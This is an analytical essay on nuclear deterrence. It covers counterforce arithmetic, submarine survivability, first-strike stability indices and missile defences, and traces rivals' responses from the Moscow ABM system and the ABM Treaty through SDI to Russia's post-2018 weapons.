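How much of a force survives an attack depends on numbers, accuracy and luck. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles in silos, and its rival aims two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 40 silos survive. If each warhead has only a 0.5 chance, the chance that both fail is 0.25, and about 250 silos survive.

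The attacker needs 2,000 warheads for this, or only 200 missiles if each carries ten. One such missile can attack five silos and destroy 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 of them on average. If the missiles in those silos also carry ten warheads each, the attacker uses ten warheads to destroy 48.

This is a larger version of the danger Jervis saw in missiles with several warheads. If both sides start with 1,000 ten-warhead missiles, the attacker ends up with 800 missiles and the victim with 40. Even if half of the warheads fail, the attacker still has 800 and the victim has 250. Building exactly what the rival builds would therefore leave both sides more frightened than before.

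However, the attacker's advantage is less useful than it looks. Forty surviving missiles carry 400 warheads, enough to ruin a country even if each is well below a megaton. The victim might also launch before the attack arrives, leaving the attacker's warheads to hit empty silos. An attacker with a twenty-to-one advantage can still lose all its cities unless its defences can stop the retaliation.

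The calculation also assumes that warheads fail independently. Suppose instead that the 0.8 reflects a one-in-five chance of a common fault, such as a guidance error that sends every warhead wide. Firing a second warhead at each silo then adds nothing. The attacker has a four-in-five chance of destroying all 1,000 silos and a one-in-five chance of destroying none. No country has ever fired hundreds of missiles at another country's silos, so no one can rule out such a fault.

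An accurate warhead is little use against a submarine that no one can find, and a single modern American missile submarine carries something like 90 warheads. Suppose a state keeps ten submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance that at least one survives is above 99.9%. Even if the rival has a 90% chance against each, at least one survives about 65% of the time. Submarines in port are much easier to destroy, since one warhead can wreck the vessel and all its missiles. A country like Britain or France, which may have only one submarine at sea, is much more exposed. These chances may not be independent either, because a breakthrough that revealed one submarine might reveal them all.

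### Did secure retaliation end the need to race?

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, argued in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) that once two states have second-strike forces, comparing the size of those forces is pointless. Extra conventional weapons help to win a war, but a state that can already destroy its rival after being attacked gains nothing from more nuclear weapons. Robert Jervis agreed that mutual vulnerability should make the status quo easy to defend and arms races unnecessary. Both knew that the superpowers had gone on racing anyway. They thought this was because leaders had not understood nuclear weapons and kept applying older ideas about military strength.

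The main evidence against this view is that weapons can lose their ability to survive an attack. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon. Russia's forces had shrunk after the Cold War, its submarines rarely went to sea and its early-warning network had gaps, while American missiles had become far more accurate. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors were also making mobile missiles easier to find, and that accurate low-yield warheads could destroy many targets with far less fallout.

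Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had been hunting supposedly untraceable weapons for decades, with considerable success. Its navy listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed and followed them with submarines of its own. In 1969 the submarine USS Lapon trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. American intelligence also worked on finding mobile missiles, partly by intercepting their communications.

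Green argued more broadly in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that Soviet and American leaders often doubted the nuclear stalemate would last, and that this doubt made it rational for them to keep competing. He also argued that the United States even used arms control to shift the competition from quantity towards quality, where it had the advantage.

Defenders of Waltz and Jervis have two replies. One is that a leader needs to be nearly certain of destroying all of a rival's weapons before attacking. Suppose the rival has 200 separate targets and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each. On average four survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is less than 2%. To raise that chance above 80%, the attacker needs about a 99.9% chance against each target. Leaders do seem to worry about the weapons that might survive. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's military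 advisers told him that an air strike would probably destroy 90% of the known missiles in Cuba, and the risk from the other 10% was one reason he chose a blockade.

This reply works much better for large arsenals than for small ones. With only 20 targets, the same 98% chance of destroying each one gives the attacker a two-in-three chance of destroying them all. The reply is also weaker in a crisis than in peacetime, because a leader who is sure that the enemy is about to fire 200 missiles may prefer to strike first and face the four that survive.

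The other reply is that the side being hunted can adapt. The Soviets made their submarines quieter, kept many of them in protected waters close to home, and put missiles on trucks. Crews can stay off the radio, hide in tunnels and use decoys. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile launchers without one confirmed kill, though the United States had not spent years studying those launchers as it had the Soviet ones. Better sensors, perhaps with AI to sort their data, may eventually favour the hunter, but the other side can try to evade each new method of finding its weapons.

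Both camps can explain the Cold War. As Waltz would expect, no leader trusted a disarming attack enough to try one. But the Soviets spent heavily to keep their weapons hidden, and they might have become vulnerable to such an attack if they had stopped. A state that can reliably retaliate doesn't seem to need as many weapons as its rival, but it still has to keep up with the rival's ability to find and destroy the ones it has.

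### What a stable balance costs

Some measures that protect a force from attack also make it more dangerous in peacetime. Wohlstetter warned that keeping armed bombers in the air would increase the risk of accidents, and it did. In January 1966 an American B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. In 1968 another B-52 crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board, and the United States then stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert.

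Vulnerable missiles create a different danger. A government that expects to lose 960 of its 1,000 silos has a strong reason to fire before the attack arrives, relying only on its warning systems. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and leaders would have had only a few minutes of that to decide. In November 1979 a training exercise showed up on the live American warning system as a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false.

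Officers caught each of these mistakes, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked. But nuclear deterrence has to keep working for as long as the weapons exist. No one knows the yearly chance of an accidental war, but if it were 1%, there would be roughly a 40% chance of one within fifty years. A state with secure submarines can wait and check whether a warning is real, so the safest way to match a rival is also the one that leaves leaders the most time.

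Even a perfectly stable nuclear balance might encourage smaller wars. If neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed, each may think it can fight a limited conventional war without risking a nuclear one. Snyder pointed this out in 1965, and strategists now call it the stability-instability paradox.

India and Pakistan are the usual example of the paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani troops had crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. India fought to push them back but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Paul Kapur, who has studied the conflict, thinks Pakistan's reasoning was almost the reverse of what the paradox suggests. Pakistan was weaker in conventional forces, so it needed the risk of nuclear escalation to deter India from using its larger army freely. On this account, that risk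 encouraged Pakistan to attack, and a more stable nuclear balance might have discouraged it.

Statistical studies haven't settled the question. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear states were much less likely than non-nuclear pairs to fight wars but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the analysis in 2015 and found no significant difference in the likelihood of either. The effect of nuclear weapons is hard to isolate because there are few nuclear pairs, and many were rivals long before they had the bomb.

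## Why can a missile defence make a first strike more tempting?

A missile defence that would fail against a full attack may still work well against a weak one, and retaliation after a first strike is likely to be weak. The victim has lost most of its missiles, and perhaps some of the commanders and radio links it needs to fire the rest. The missiles it can still launch go up late and in small groups. A modest number of interceptors might stop most of them, so a missile defence is most useful to a state that strikes first.

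### Twenty warheads or 820

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and either can destroy 80% of the other's in a first strike. If neither has a defence, 200 warheads land on the side that strikes first and 1,000 on the other. If each can intercept 180 warheads, 20 land on the side that strikes first and 820 on the other. The interceptors stop 90% of the retaliation but only 18% of the first strike.

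Now 180 fewer warheads hit each country, whether it strikes first or second, and striking first still reduces the number that hit it by 800. So a leader who is certain of war gains no more from striking first than before. The defence matters to a leader who is unsure, because a country that starts a war would now suffer much less damage.

This simplified example treats all warheads as equally destructive, and it assumes that interceptors survive the first strike and work as well against a massed attack as against a scattered one. An attacker would probably strike the radars first, in which case more than 820 warheads would get through.

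The simpler version also ignores the warheads the attacker uses up in the disarming attack. In the model of nuclear exchanges in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), an attacker sends about 40% of its warheads against the rival's missiles once each vulnerable missile carries at least two warheads. If the attacker uses 400 warheads this way, the side that goes second is hit by 600 without defences and 420 with them. Going first then cuts the damage by a factor of three without defences and 21 with them, compared with five and 41 in the simpler version.

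### Each side's fear of the other

Neither side needs to want a war for this to be dangerous, because each may fear that the other is about to strike. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) compares this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may suspect that the householder thinks so. Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could multiply as each side allowed for the other's fear.

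Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who became an analyst, expressed this worry as a calculation. In a 2008 memoir published by RAND, a research institute, he objected that planners had compared striking first with peace, which involves no losses, so striking first always looked foolish. He thought that leaders in a crisis might instead compare it with waiting. The expected loss from waiting is the loss from being struck first, multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks.

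In the example without defences, a country that strikes first is hit by 200 warheads. If it waits, the expected number is 1,000 multiplied by the chance that its rival attacks, so waiting is better unless that chance is above 20%. With defences, the country is hit by 20 warheads if it strikes first and 820 if its rival does, so the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 3% chance that the other will attack by mistake. Without defences, both have good reason to wait, and each can see that the other does. With defences, a 3% chance is enough to give each a reason to strike first. Each government can work out that the other now has this reason too, so it raises its estimate of the chance of an attack, which strengthens the case for striking first.

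Real leaders don't decide this mechanically. Firing over a 3% risk of attack means choosing a certain war over a 97% chance of none, and most people would hesitate. The threshold doesn't predict when anyone would fire, but it does show that with a defence, a smaller fear of attack can be enough to make a first strike tempting.

A missile defence may also make false alarms more dangerous. In *The strategy of conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. In the example, defences reduce the number of warheads that hit a country after it launches on a false alarm from 200 to 20, while 820 still hit it if it misses a real attack. A government that weighs the errors this way would launch on weaker evidence.

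Canavan found one reason for comfort in a case without defences. Before a crisis, neither side knows which would get to fire first, and this uncertainty gives both a reason to avoid one. On his scale, where lower is better, striking first scores 0.33, going second 0.74 and staying out 0.38. Staying out scores above zero because the model assumes fairly aggressive states that want to damage each other. A state sure of going first would choose war, but one with even odds would expect a score of about 0.54 and stay out. It would need to be more than 88% sure of going first before fighting looked better. The uncertainty helps much less once a crisis has begun and one side thinks it can fire first.

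### The first-strike stability index

In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), the RAND analysts Kent and Thaler set out a method for comparing the temptation to strike first under different combinations of forces. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. This is narrower than crisis stability because it leaves out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which Kent did not think anyone could quantify. Davis, also at RAND, tried to model the leaders' decisions as well as the forces in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989).

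The index is the product of two ratios, one for each side, of the cost of striking first to the cost of striking second. An index of 1 means that striking first brings no advantage, and an index near zero means a large advantage. If cost is simply the number of warheads that land, the index without defences is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With defences, each ratio is 20/820, and the index falls to about 0.0006.

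Kent did not measure cost in warheads, however. His formula was

C = D(own) + 0.3 × [1 − D(rival)]

where D is the share of what a country values that the war destroys. The 0.3 reflects his assumption that leaders care much more about limiting their own losses than about hurting the enemy. If both countries lose 70%, each has a cost of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. A country's cost falls to zero only if it escapes unharmed and destroys everything its rival values.

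Using this formula requires some way to turn warheads into damage. Canavan assumed that each side has about 1,000 important targets and that each extra warhead does slightly less damage than the last, so that n warheads destroy a share of 1 − e^(−n/1000). Applying his rule to the example gives these results:

| | Cost of striking first | Cost of going second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
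| Each side can stop 180 warheads | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The index still falls, but only to a little under a third of its earlier value. Counting warheads makes it fall to about a seventieth, from 0.04 to 0.0006. Much of that larger drop therefore comes from treating 20 warheads as only a tenth as bad as 200. If the 20 fell on the country's largest cities, even the smaller drop would be an exaggeration.

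We can be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) analysed the superpowers and concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability if it competed with the other side's missiles. They also thought that first-strike stability was robust at the time, which left some margin for erosion.

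### What it takes to undo a defence

If a rival can intercept 180 warheads, a state that wants 200 to get through after the rival's first strike needs 380 to survive it. If only 20% survive, the state must start with 1,900, which is 900 more than it needed before the rival had a defence. That is five new warheads for each one the rival can intercept. If the rival does the same, both spend heavily to regain the deterrent they had.

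Even then, striking first is more tempting than it was at the start. With 1,900 warheads each, 200 land on the side that strikes first and 1,720 on the other. The index, counted in warheads, is about 0.014, still well below the original 0.04. Building more warheads at the same survival rate can bring the index closer to 0.04 but never back to it.

Protecting the existing warheads works much better. If 38% of them survive a first strike instead of 20%, each side can keep its original 1,000. Then 200 land on the side that strikes first and 820 on the other, and the index is about 0.06, slightly better than with no defences. Kent and colleagues likewise found that the types of weapon and how they are based affect stability more than their total number does, and that cutting numbers alone could reduce stability. Schelling had argued similarly in *The strategy of conflict* that a low treaty limit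 on missiles could be more dangerous than a high one, because deterrence depends on how many are left after a first strike.

### The case for protecting people

Many people reject the idea that a government should leave its citizens exposed to attack for the sake of stability. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that the Cold War view of missile defences as "destabilizing" is outdated, and that the United States should defend itself against Russian and Chinese missiles.

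*Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), written for the Pentagon at the Hudson Institute, makes an older and more detailed case for missile defence. It quotes estimates, which Donald Brennan took from McNamara, that some possible wars of the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans if the country had no such defence. A defence costing $10–20 billion could reduce that to between 10 and 40 million. Brennan thought the country might then recover within five to ten years, but might never recover without the defence. The report also argues that a country that expects to survive can make more believable promises to defend its allies.

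Brennan began his moral argument by imagining that each superpower let the other bury nuclear mines under its cities. The mines would deter in much the same way as missiles do, but citizens would be appalled if their government called this arrangement defence. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes his view that "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians" and a remark by the strategist Fred Iklé comparing this kind of deterrence to killing hostages.

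According to Boylan and colleagues, supporters of assured destruction never answered the moral objection directly, because they assumed that the threat would work and no one would have to carry it out. That is a poor answer, since no one can guarantee that deterrence will always work. The objection still stands, but it doesn't settle whether to build a defence, because a defence that makes war more likely may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

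On Brennan's figures, a defence that reduced deaths in a war from 120 million to 40 million would still save lives on average unless it made war more than three times as likely. If it reduced them to 10 million, the limit would be twelve times. This is a serious argument for defence, and saying only that defence is destabilising doesn't refute it.

But the figures assume that the Soviet Union would keep the same forces and attack in the same way. If it added enough warheads to cancel out the defence, deaths would rise back towards 120 million, and no saved lives would offset any increase in the risk of war. So the argument for protecting people depends heavily on how the rival responds.

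In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), Charles Glaser argued that the world could be more dangerous even if defences worked very well. A small technical advance changes little when each side can deliver thousands of warheads, but if defences cut that number to five, a country that finds a way to deliver fifty can devastate its rival and suffer far less in return. Both sides would keep looking for such an advance and fearing that the other had found one. Glaser also thought the superpowers might be more willing to fight a conventional war if they feared nuclear war less. He makes a good case against assuming that better defences always mean more safety, but he doesn't show that leaving cities open to attack is always best.

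McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought missile defence would achieve too little. He wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". If he was right, a defence that cut the number of warheads landing from 200 to 20 would hardly matter to those leaders, and it is hard to see why it would tempt them to attack.

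Critics of missile defence have sometimes argued both that it would not work and that it would make a first strike more tempting. They can reconcile these claims only by comparing, as Kent did, the damage a country would suffer if it struck first with the damage it would suffer if its rival did. In peacetime, no leader would consider a first strike that brought 20 warheads in retaliation, but a leader who expects the rival to strike first and land 820 may consider it.

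### Defending the missiles instead

A defence can also protect a country's weapons while leaving its cities exposed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Case For Missile Defense* (1969) argued that Sentinel, a planned US system, would protect missiles better than cities.

Interceptors that protect missiles affect stability very differently from interceptors that protect cities. Suppose an attacker uses 400 warheads to destroy 800 of the victim's 1,000, an average of two each. If the victim's interceptors stop 180 of the 400, the remaining 220 destroy only 440, and 560 survive to retaliate.

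| Where each side puts its interceptors | Warheads that land on the side that strikes first | Warheads that land on the other side | Index (counted in warheads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interceptors | 200 | 600 | 0.11 |
| Around cities | 20 | 420 | 0.002 |
| Around missiles | 560 | 600 | 0.87 |

The same 180 interceptors almost remove the advantage of going first if they protect missiles, and greatly increase it if they protect cities. Protecting missiles is the strongest argument for defence, but a rival may not trust that the defence will stay limited to silos, especially if the radars cover the whole country and the state could later add interceptors near its cities.

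### Small attacks and uncertain attackers

A small defence against accidental or unauthorised launches is also easier to justify. If each side in the original example could stop only ten warheads, striking first would look better once the chance of being attacked exceeded about 19%, instead of 20%. Kent and Thaler thought there might be a level of defence that could deal with accidents, unauthorised attacks and third countries without undermining first-strike stability, although they judged that the first phase of the American system then under discussion would exceed it. That level depends on how many warheads the rival expects to survive a first strike. Stopping ten warheads would remove a twentieth of the surviving force if the rival expects to keep 200, but half of it if the rival expects to keep 20.

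Boylan and colleagues made a related argument for defending Washington. In a crisis with the Soviet Union, a third party might fire a few missiles at the capital in the hope of starting a war between the superpowers. A defence that stopped them would reduce the pressure to act quickly by giving the president time to find out who had fired. A limited defence of a capital also seems unlikely to be much help to a country planning a first strike.

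They also argued that a defence complicates an attacker's plans. An attacker that can't tell which warheads will get through may decide not to attack, so the defence can succeed without firing an interceptor. This works well for missile silos, because a state planning a disarming strike needs to be confident of destroying nearly everything. A defence around cities also makes the rival unsure whether its retaliation would get through. The rival will probably assume that the interceptors work very well, and build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. But an attacker can't be sure of its own shield either. If its interceptors stop only 90 of the 200 surviving warheads instead of 180, then 110 land on its territory. That should deter a cautious leader, though perhaps not one who is convinced that war is coming anyway.

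Brennan's most ambitious proposal was to limit missiles and expand defences at the same time. He thought this could achieve roughly the same result as deep cuts in missiles, with less need for inspections that the Soviets would refuse. Fifty hidden missiles could be decisive if both sides had given up their defences and nearly all their weapons, but they would matter much less if each side could intercept several hundred. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who opposed missile defence, agreed that defences might be a good thing if both sides froze their offensive forces, but he didn't believe they would.

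The transition to complete missile defences on both sides would be dangerous. Suppose both sides keep 1,000 warheads and slowly add interceptors, and a first strike still destroys 80% of the victim's force. Once each side can stop 200 warheads, the attacker can stop all 200 that the victim has left, while 800 of its own get through. Striking first would continue to leave the attacker unharmed and the victim damaged until each side could stop all 1,000. Cutting missiles at the same time would shorten this period, and defending the missiles first would make it less dangerous. Kent and Thaler thought that both countries would also have to keep effective bombers throughout. Bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack, but they could still retaliate because missile interceptors cannot stop them.

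## How have rivals answered missile defences?

A state that fears a rival's missile defence can add warheads, hide them among decoys, route them around the interceptors, attack the defence itself or negotiate limits on it. Governments have planned or done all of these since the 1960s, but they often had other motives for building the same weapons, which makes it harder to show that missile defence was the reason.

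### The defence of Moscow

The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the early 1960s. Its interceptors, which NATO called Galosh, carried nuclear warheads designed to explode above the atmosphere, near incoming warheads. The Soviets planned 128 launchers but stopped at 64.

The United States responded to the missile defence around Moscow with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. It deployed Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, usually with ten, in 1971. A submarine with 16 Poseidons carried about 160 warheads, enough to exhaust the Moscow system's interceptors more than twice over. American planners reportedly assigned more than 100 missiles to destroying the system's radars and launchers, so the defence may have increased the number of warheads aimed at the Moscow region.

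Soviet missile defences were only part of the reason the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles. American officials justified the warheads as a way through those defences, and some analysts feared that a new line of Soviet interceptors near Tallinn was a second missile defence, although it turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. But multiple warheads also let the Air Force hit more targets without buying more missiles, which McNamara was refusing to pay for. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), a history of the programme, Ted Greenwood found that its supporters wanted it for several different reasons. The United States also deployed most of these missiles after 1972, when a treaty had already limited the Soviet defence, so Soviet interceptors probably helped to start the programme but don't explain why it continued.

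Britain is a much clearer case of a country answering missile defences. It could count on having only one Polaris submarine at sea, with 16 missiles and 48 warheads, fewer than the 64 interceptors around Moscow. British governments thought that deterring the Soviet Union meant being able to destroy Moscow, and even a small defence might prevent that. So in the 1970s Britain secretly developed Chevaline, a new front end for its missiles. Engineers removed one of the three warheads from each missile, hardened the other two against nearby nuclear explosions, and used the space for decoys and a small craft to release them. The project had cost about £1 billion by the time the government told Parliament about it in 1980.

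The 64 interceptors were a minor problem for the United States but threatened to make the British deterrent useless. Britain had little other reason to spend this money, since two warheads do less damage than three.

### Sentinel and Safeguard

The United States changed the purpose of its missile defence before finishing it. Sentinel, the limited system that McNamara announced in 1967, would have put interceptors near big cities, and many residents objected to nuclear-armed missiles in the suburbs. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote. The Army completed one site, in North Dakota, with 100 interceptors. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut it down within months.

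The Soviet response is harder to identify. The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its missiles from the mid-1970s, but by then the United States had agreed to limit its defence, and the Soviets had American multiple-warhead missiles to catch up with. They also deployed a small number of missiles that could put a warhead briefly into orbit and attack from the south, avoiding radars that faced north. Soviet designers began work on these before the United States had decided to deploy a missile defence, so they may not have been a response to one.

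### The price of one more warhead

McNamara's main objection to a heavy defence was that the Soviets could cancel it out cheaply. The cost-exchange ratio measures this by comparing what the attacker pays to get another warhead through with what the defender pays to stop it. If the attacker pays less, the ratio is below 1 and the defender loses a spending race.

Suppose an extra warhead costs $20 million, an interceptor costs $10 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead to be reasonably sure of hitting it. Each side spends $20 million, so the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is 1. Now suppose the attacker adds nine metal-coated balloons at $100,000 each, which raises its spending to $20.9 million. The balloons travel alongside the warhead because there is no air in space to slow them, and the defender may not be able to tell them apart from it. The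 defender then needs 20 interceptors, two for each object, at a cost of $200 million, and the ratio falls to about 0.1.

Each interceptor can offset many more warheads when it defends missile silos than when it defends cities. Suppose an attacker aims one warhead at each of 100 silos, and the defender has 20 perfect interceptors and secretly chooses 20 silos to protect. The attacker doesn't know which 20 are protected, so to be sure of destroying all 100 it must add a second warhead for every silo, or 100 more warheads to overcome 20 interceptors. A defender can't do this with cities, because it has to protect all of them and the attacker can send extra warheads to the largest.

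A rich country can afford a defence that costs more than the missiles it is meant to stop if its rival is much poorer. The United States might reasonably spend ten dollars on defence for every dollar North Korea spends on missiles, a ratio of 0.1, but the same ratio would have been ruinous against the Soviet Union.

### The ABM Treaty

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country 100 interceptors around its capital and 100 around a missile field, and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. The treaty banned nationwide defences and interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space.

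In 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told McNamara that defences were moral and only offensive weapons were dangerous. By 1972 the Soviets had more practical reasons to accept limits on defences, because their own system could not stop a large American attack and they feared that American engineers would build a better one. Nixon had reason to accept limits too, since Congress barely supported the Safeguard system and seemed unlikely to pay for anything bigger.

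Limiting defences did not at first stop the build-up of offensive weapons, although supporters had hoped it would remove the need for more. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and during the 1970s the United States roughly doubled its long-range warheads and the Soviet Union roughly tripled its own. Each side could now be confident of destroying the other's cities, but both still wanted to destroy the other's missiles, which multiple warheads made easier. The treaty probably prevented a further build-up to overwhelm interceptors, though this is impossible to measure. It also helped Britain, because Chevaline had to get past at most 100 interceptors.

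### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It explored interceptors and lasers in space as well as weapons on the ground.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan, said in 1985 that the United States should deploy a missile defence only if it worked, could survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to defeat it. The last condition made the cost-exchange ratio a test for policy. The survival condition matters because a rival has a reason to destroy a defensive satellite at the start of a crisis if the satellite can stop a missile attack but is easy to shoot down.

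For years, debate about the Soviet reaction relied on memoirs and public statements. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) instead uses official Soviet documents, mainly papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry.

The Soviet Union at first responded to Reagan's missile defence proposal with little more than public anger. The Soviet commission that coordinated military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything that could be linked to the proposal. A later commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

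The defence industry wanted to build something similar anyway. In July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and one for space weapons. Most of their projects were older than the programmes themselves. The space programme included the Mir space station, which Podvig thinks the industry probably added to secure its funding.

The best known of these projects was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, begun in 1976. The 1985 decisions sped up work on a test spacecraft that had no usable weapon. By early 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft launched in May, but an error in its guidance software kept it from reaching orbit. By September all work on a successor had stopped.

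The Soviets then looked for ways to defeat an American system rather than copy it. In July 1987 the leadership considered plans for missiles that would burn their engines more briefly, spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, and carry better decoys. One design would have given a large missile eight second stages, so that early in the flight a defence in space would face eight targets instead of one. Other plans called for attacking the American satellites directly, and at one point officials discussed putting as many as a hundred anti-satellite interceptors on ordinary silo-based missiles.

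Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The plans for protecting Soviet missiles were only for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, so the Soviets never carried them out. SDI did not deploy a working defence either, but Soviet planners seem to have concluded that such a defence would have failed both of Nitze's harder tests, since they could destroy its satellites and get missiles past it for less than it would cost to build.

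### Did Star Wars help end the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's admirers believe that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford and forced it to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has long thought it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. SDI certainly worried Gorbachev. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would limit the programme, and he withdrew the offer when Reagan refused.

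The documents fit this story badly. The Soviets agreed to return to arms talks in 1984, before their military planners had seriously taken SDI into account, and did not change their main positions. Few of the projects they later labelled responses to SDI were new, so the extra cost was small. Moving money from weapons to civilian industry became a prominent subject only in about 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI. Soviet leaders dropped their demand for limits on SDI in 1987, once they were confident they could defeat it cheaply. Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder and strengthened Soviet officials who wanted to continue the arms race.

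Kataev's papers cover weapons programmes more fully than Gorbachev's private fears, so SDI could have added to a general sense that the Soviet economy was falling behind without leaving much trace in them. The stronger claim, that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to disarm, looks wrong. If anything, the Reykjavik offer suggests that the two countries might have agreed on deep cuts sooner without SDI.

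### After the treaty

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, mainly to build a defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never entered into force, and Russia already had reasons to dislike it, since keeping several warheads on each old missile was cheaper than building many new ones. But Russia had said in advance that its acceptance depended on the ABM Treaty, so the declaration is fairly good evidence that Russia was responding to the American withdrawal.

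The American defence has only 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, which try to destroy warheads in space by colliding with them. They have hit their targets in about 12 of roughly 20 tests since 1999. If each interceptor had a 60% chance of hitting and crews fired four at every warhead, all four would miss about 2.6% of the time. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 warheads, with about a three-in-four chance of stopping them all.

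Even that is generous, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently and that a real attack would resemble a planned test. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) note in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence since the 1950s without showing that any of its systems can stop even one long-range missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. They expect that for the next 15 years the current system will cope with only a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures.

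Russia had more than a thousand warheads on long-range missiles, so 44 interceptors could barely affect its ability to retaliate. Its deployed long-range arsenal shrank after the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, though some critics had expected a rapid build-up. Russia agreed to further limits in the New START treaty of 2010.

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons and presented them as an answer to American missile defence. Whether Russia would have built them anyway depends on the weapon.

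| Weapon | Evidence that missile defence was a cause | Evidence that Russia had other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Avangard**, a glider that a long-range missile releases to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere | It appears to descend from a Soviet project of 1987 for defeating SDI. | Designers had a promising project to keep alive. |
| **Sarmat**, a very large long-range missile | It can carry many decoys and attack over the South Pole. | Russia needed to replace an ageing Soviet missile that came from a factory in Ukraine. |
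| **Burevestnik**, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | It flies low, where interceptors designed for space can't reach it. | Russian bombers already carried cruise missiles that fly low. |
| **Poseidon**, a nuclear-powered torpedo | It avoids missile defences entirely. | Soviet designers had considered a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s. |
| **Kinzhal**, a missile that aircraft launch | Its speed makes it hard for regional defences to stop. | It is useful in conventional war, and Russia has fired it at Ukraine. |

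Avangard has the best-documented link to American missile defences. Podvig traces it back to Albatros, a Soviet glider that was approved in 1987 and flight-tested twice in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its response to the new American defences. Avangard entered service in 2019, so a defence that the United States proposed but never built seems to have led to a weapon that Russia deployed more than thirty years later.

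Russia would almost certainly have built something like Sarmat, and probably Kinzhal, even without American missile defences. Burevestnik and Poseidon are harder to explain, because Russia's existing missiles could already overwhelm the American system. Russian planners may have feared a much larger defence in future, since no treaty limited one any longer. Putin may also have wanted the prestige, and the weapons industry may have cited American missile defence to win money for its projects, as it did in 1985. Missile defence probably explains the direction of much of this work better than its scale.

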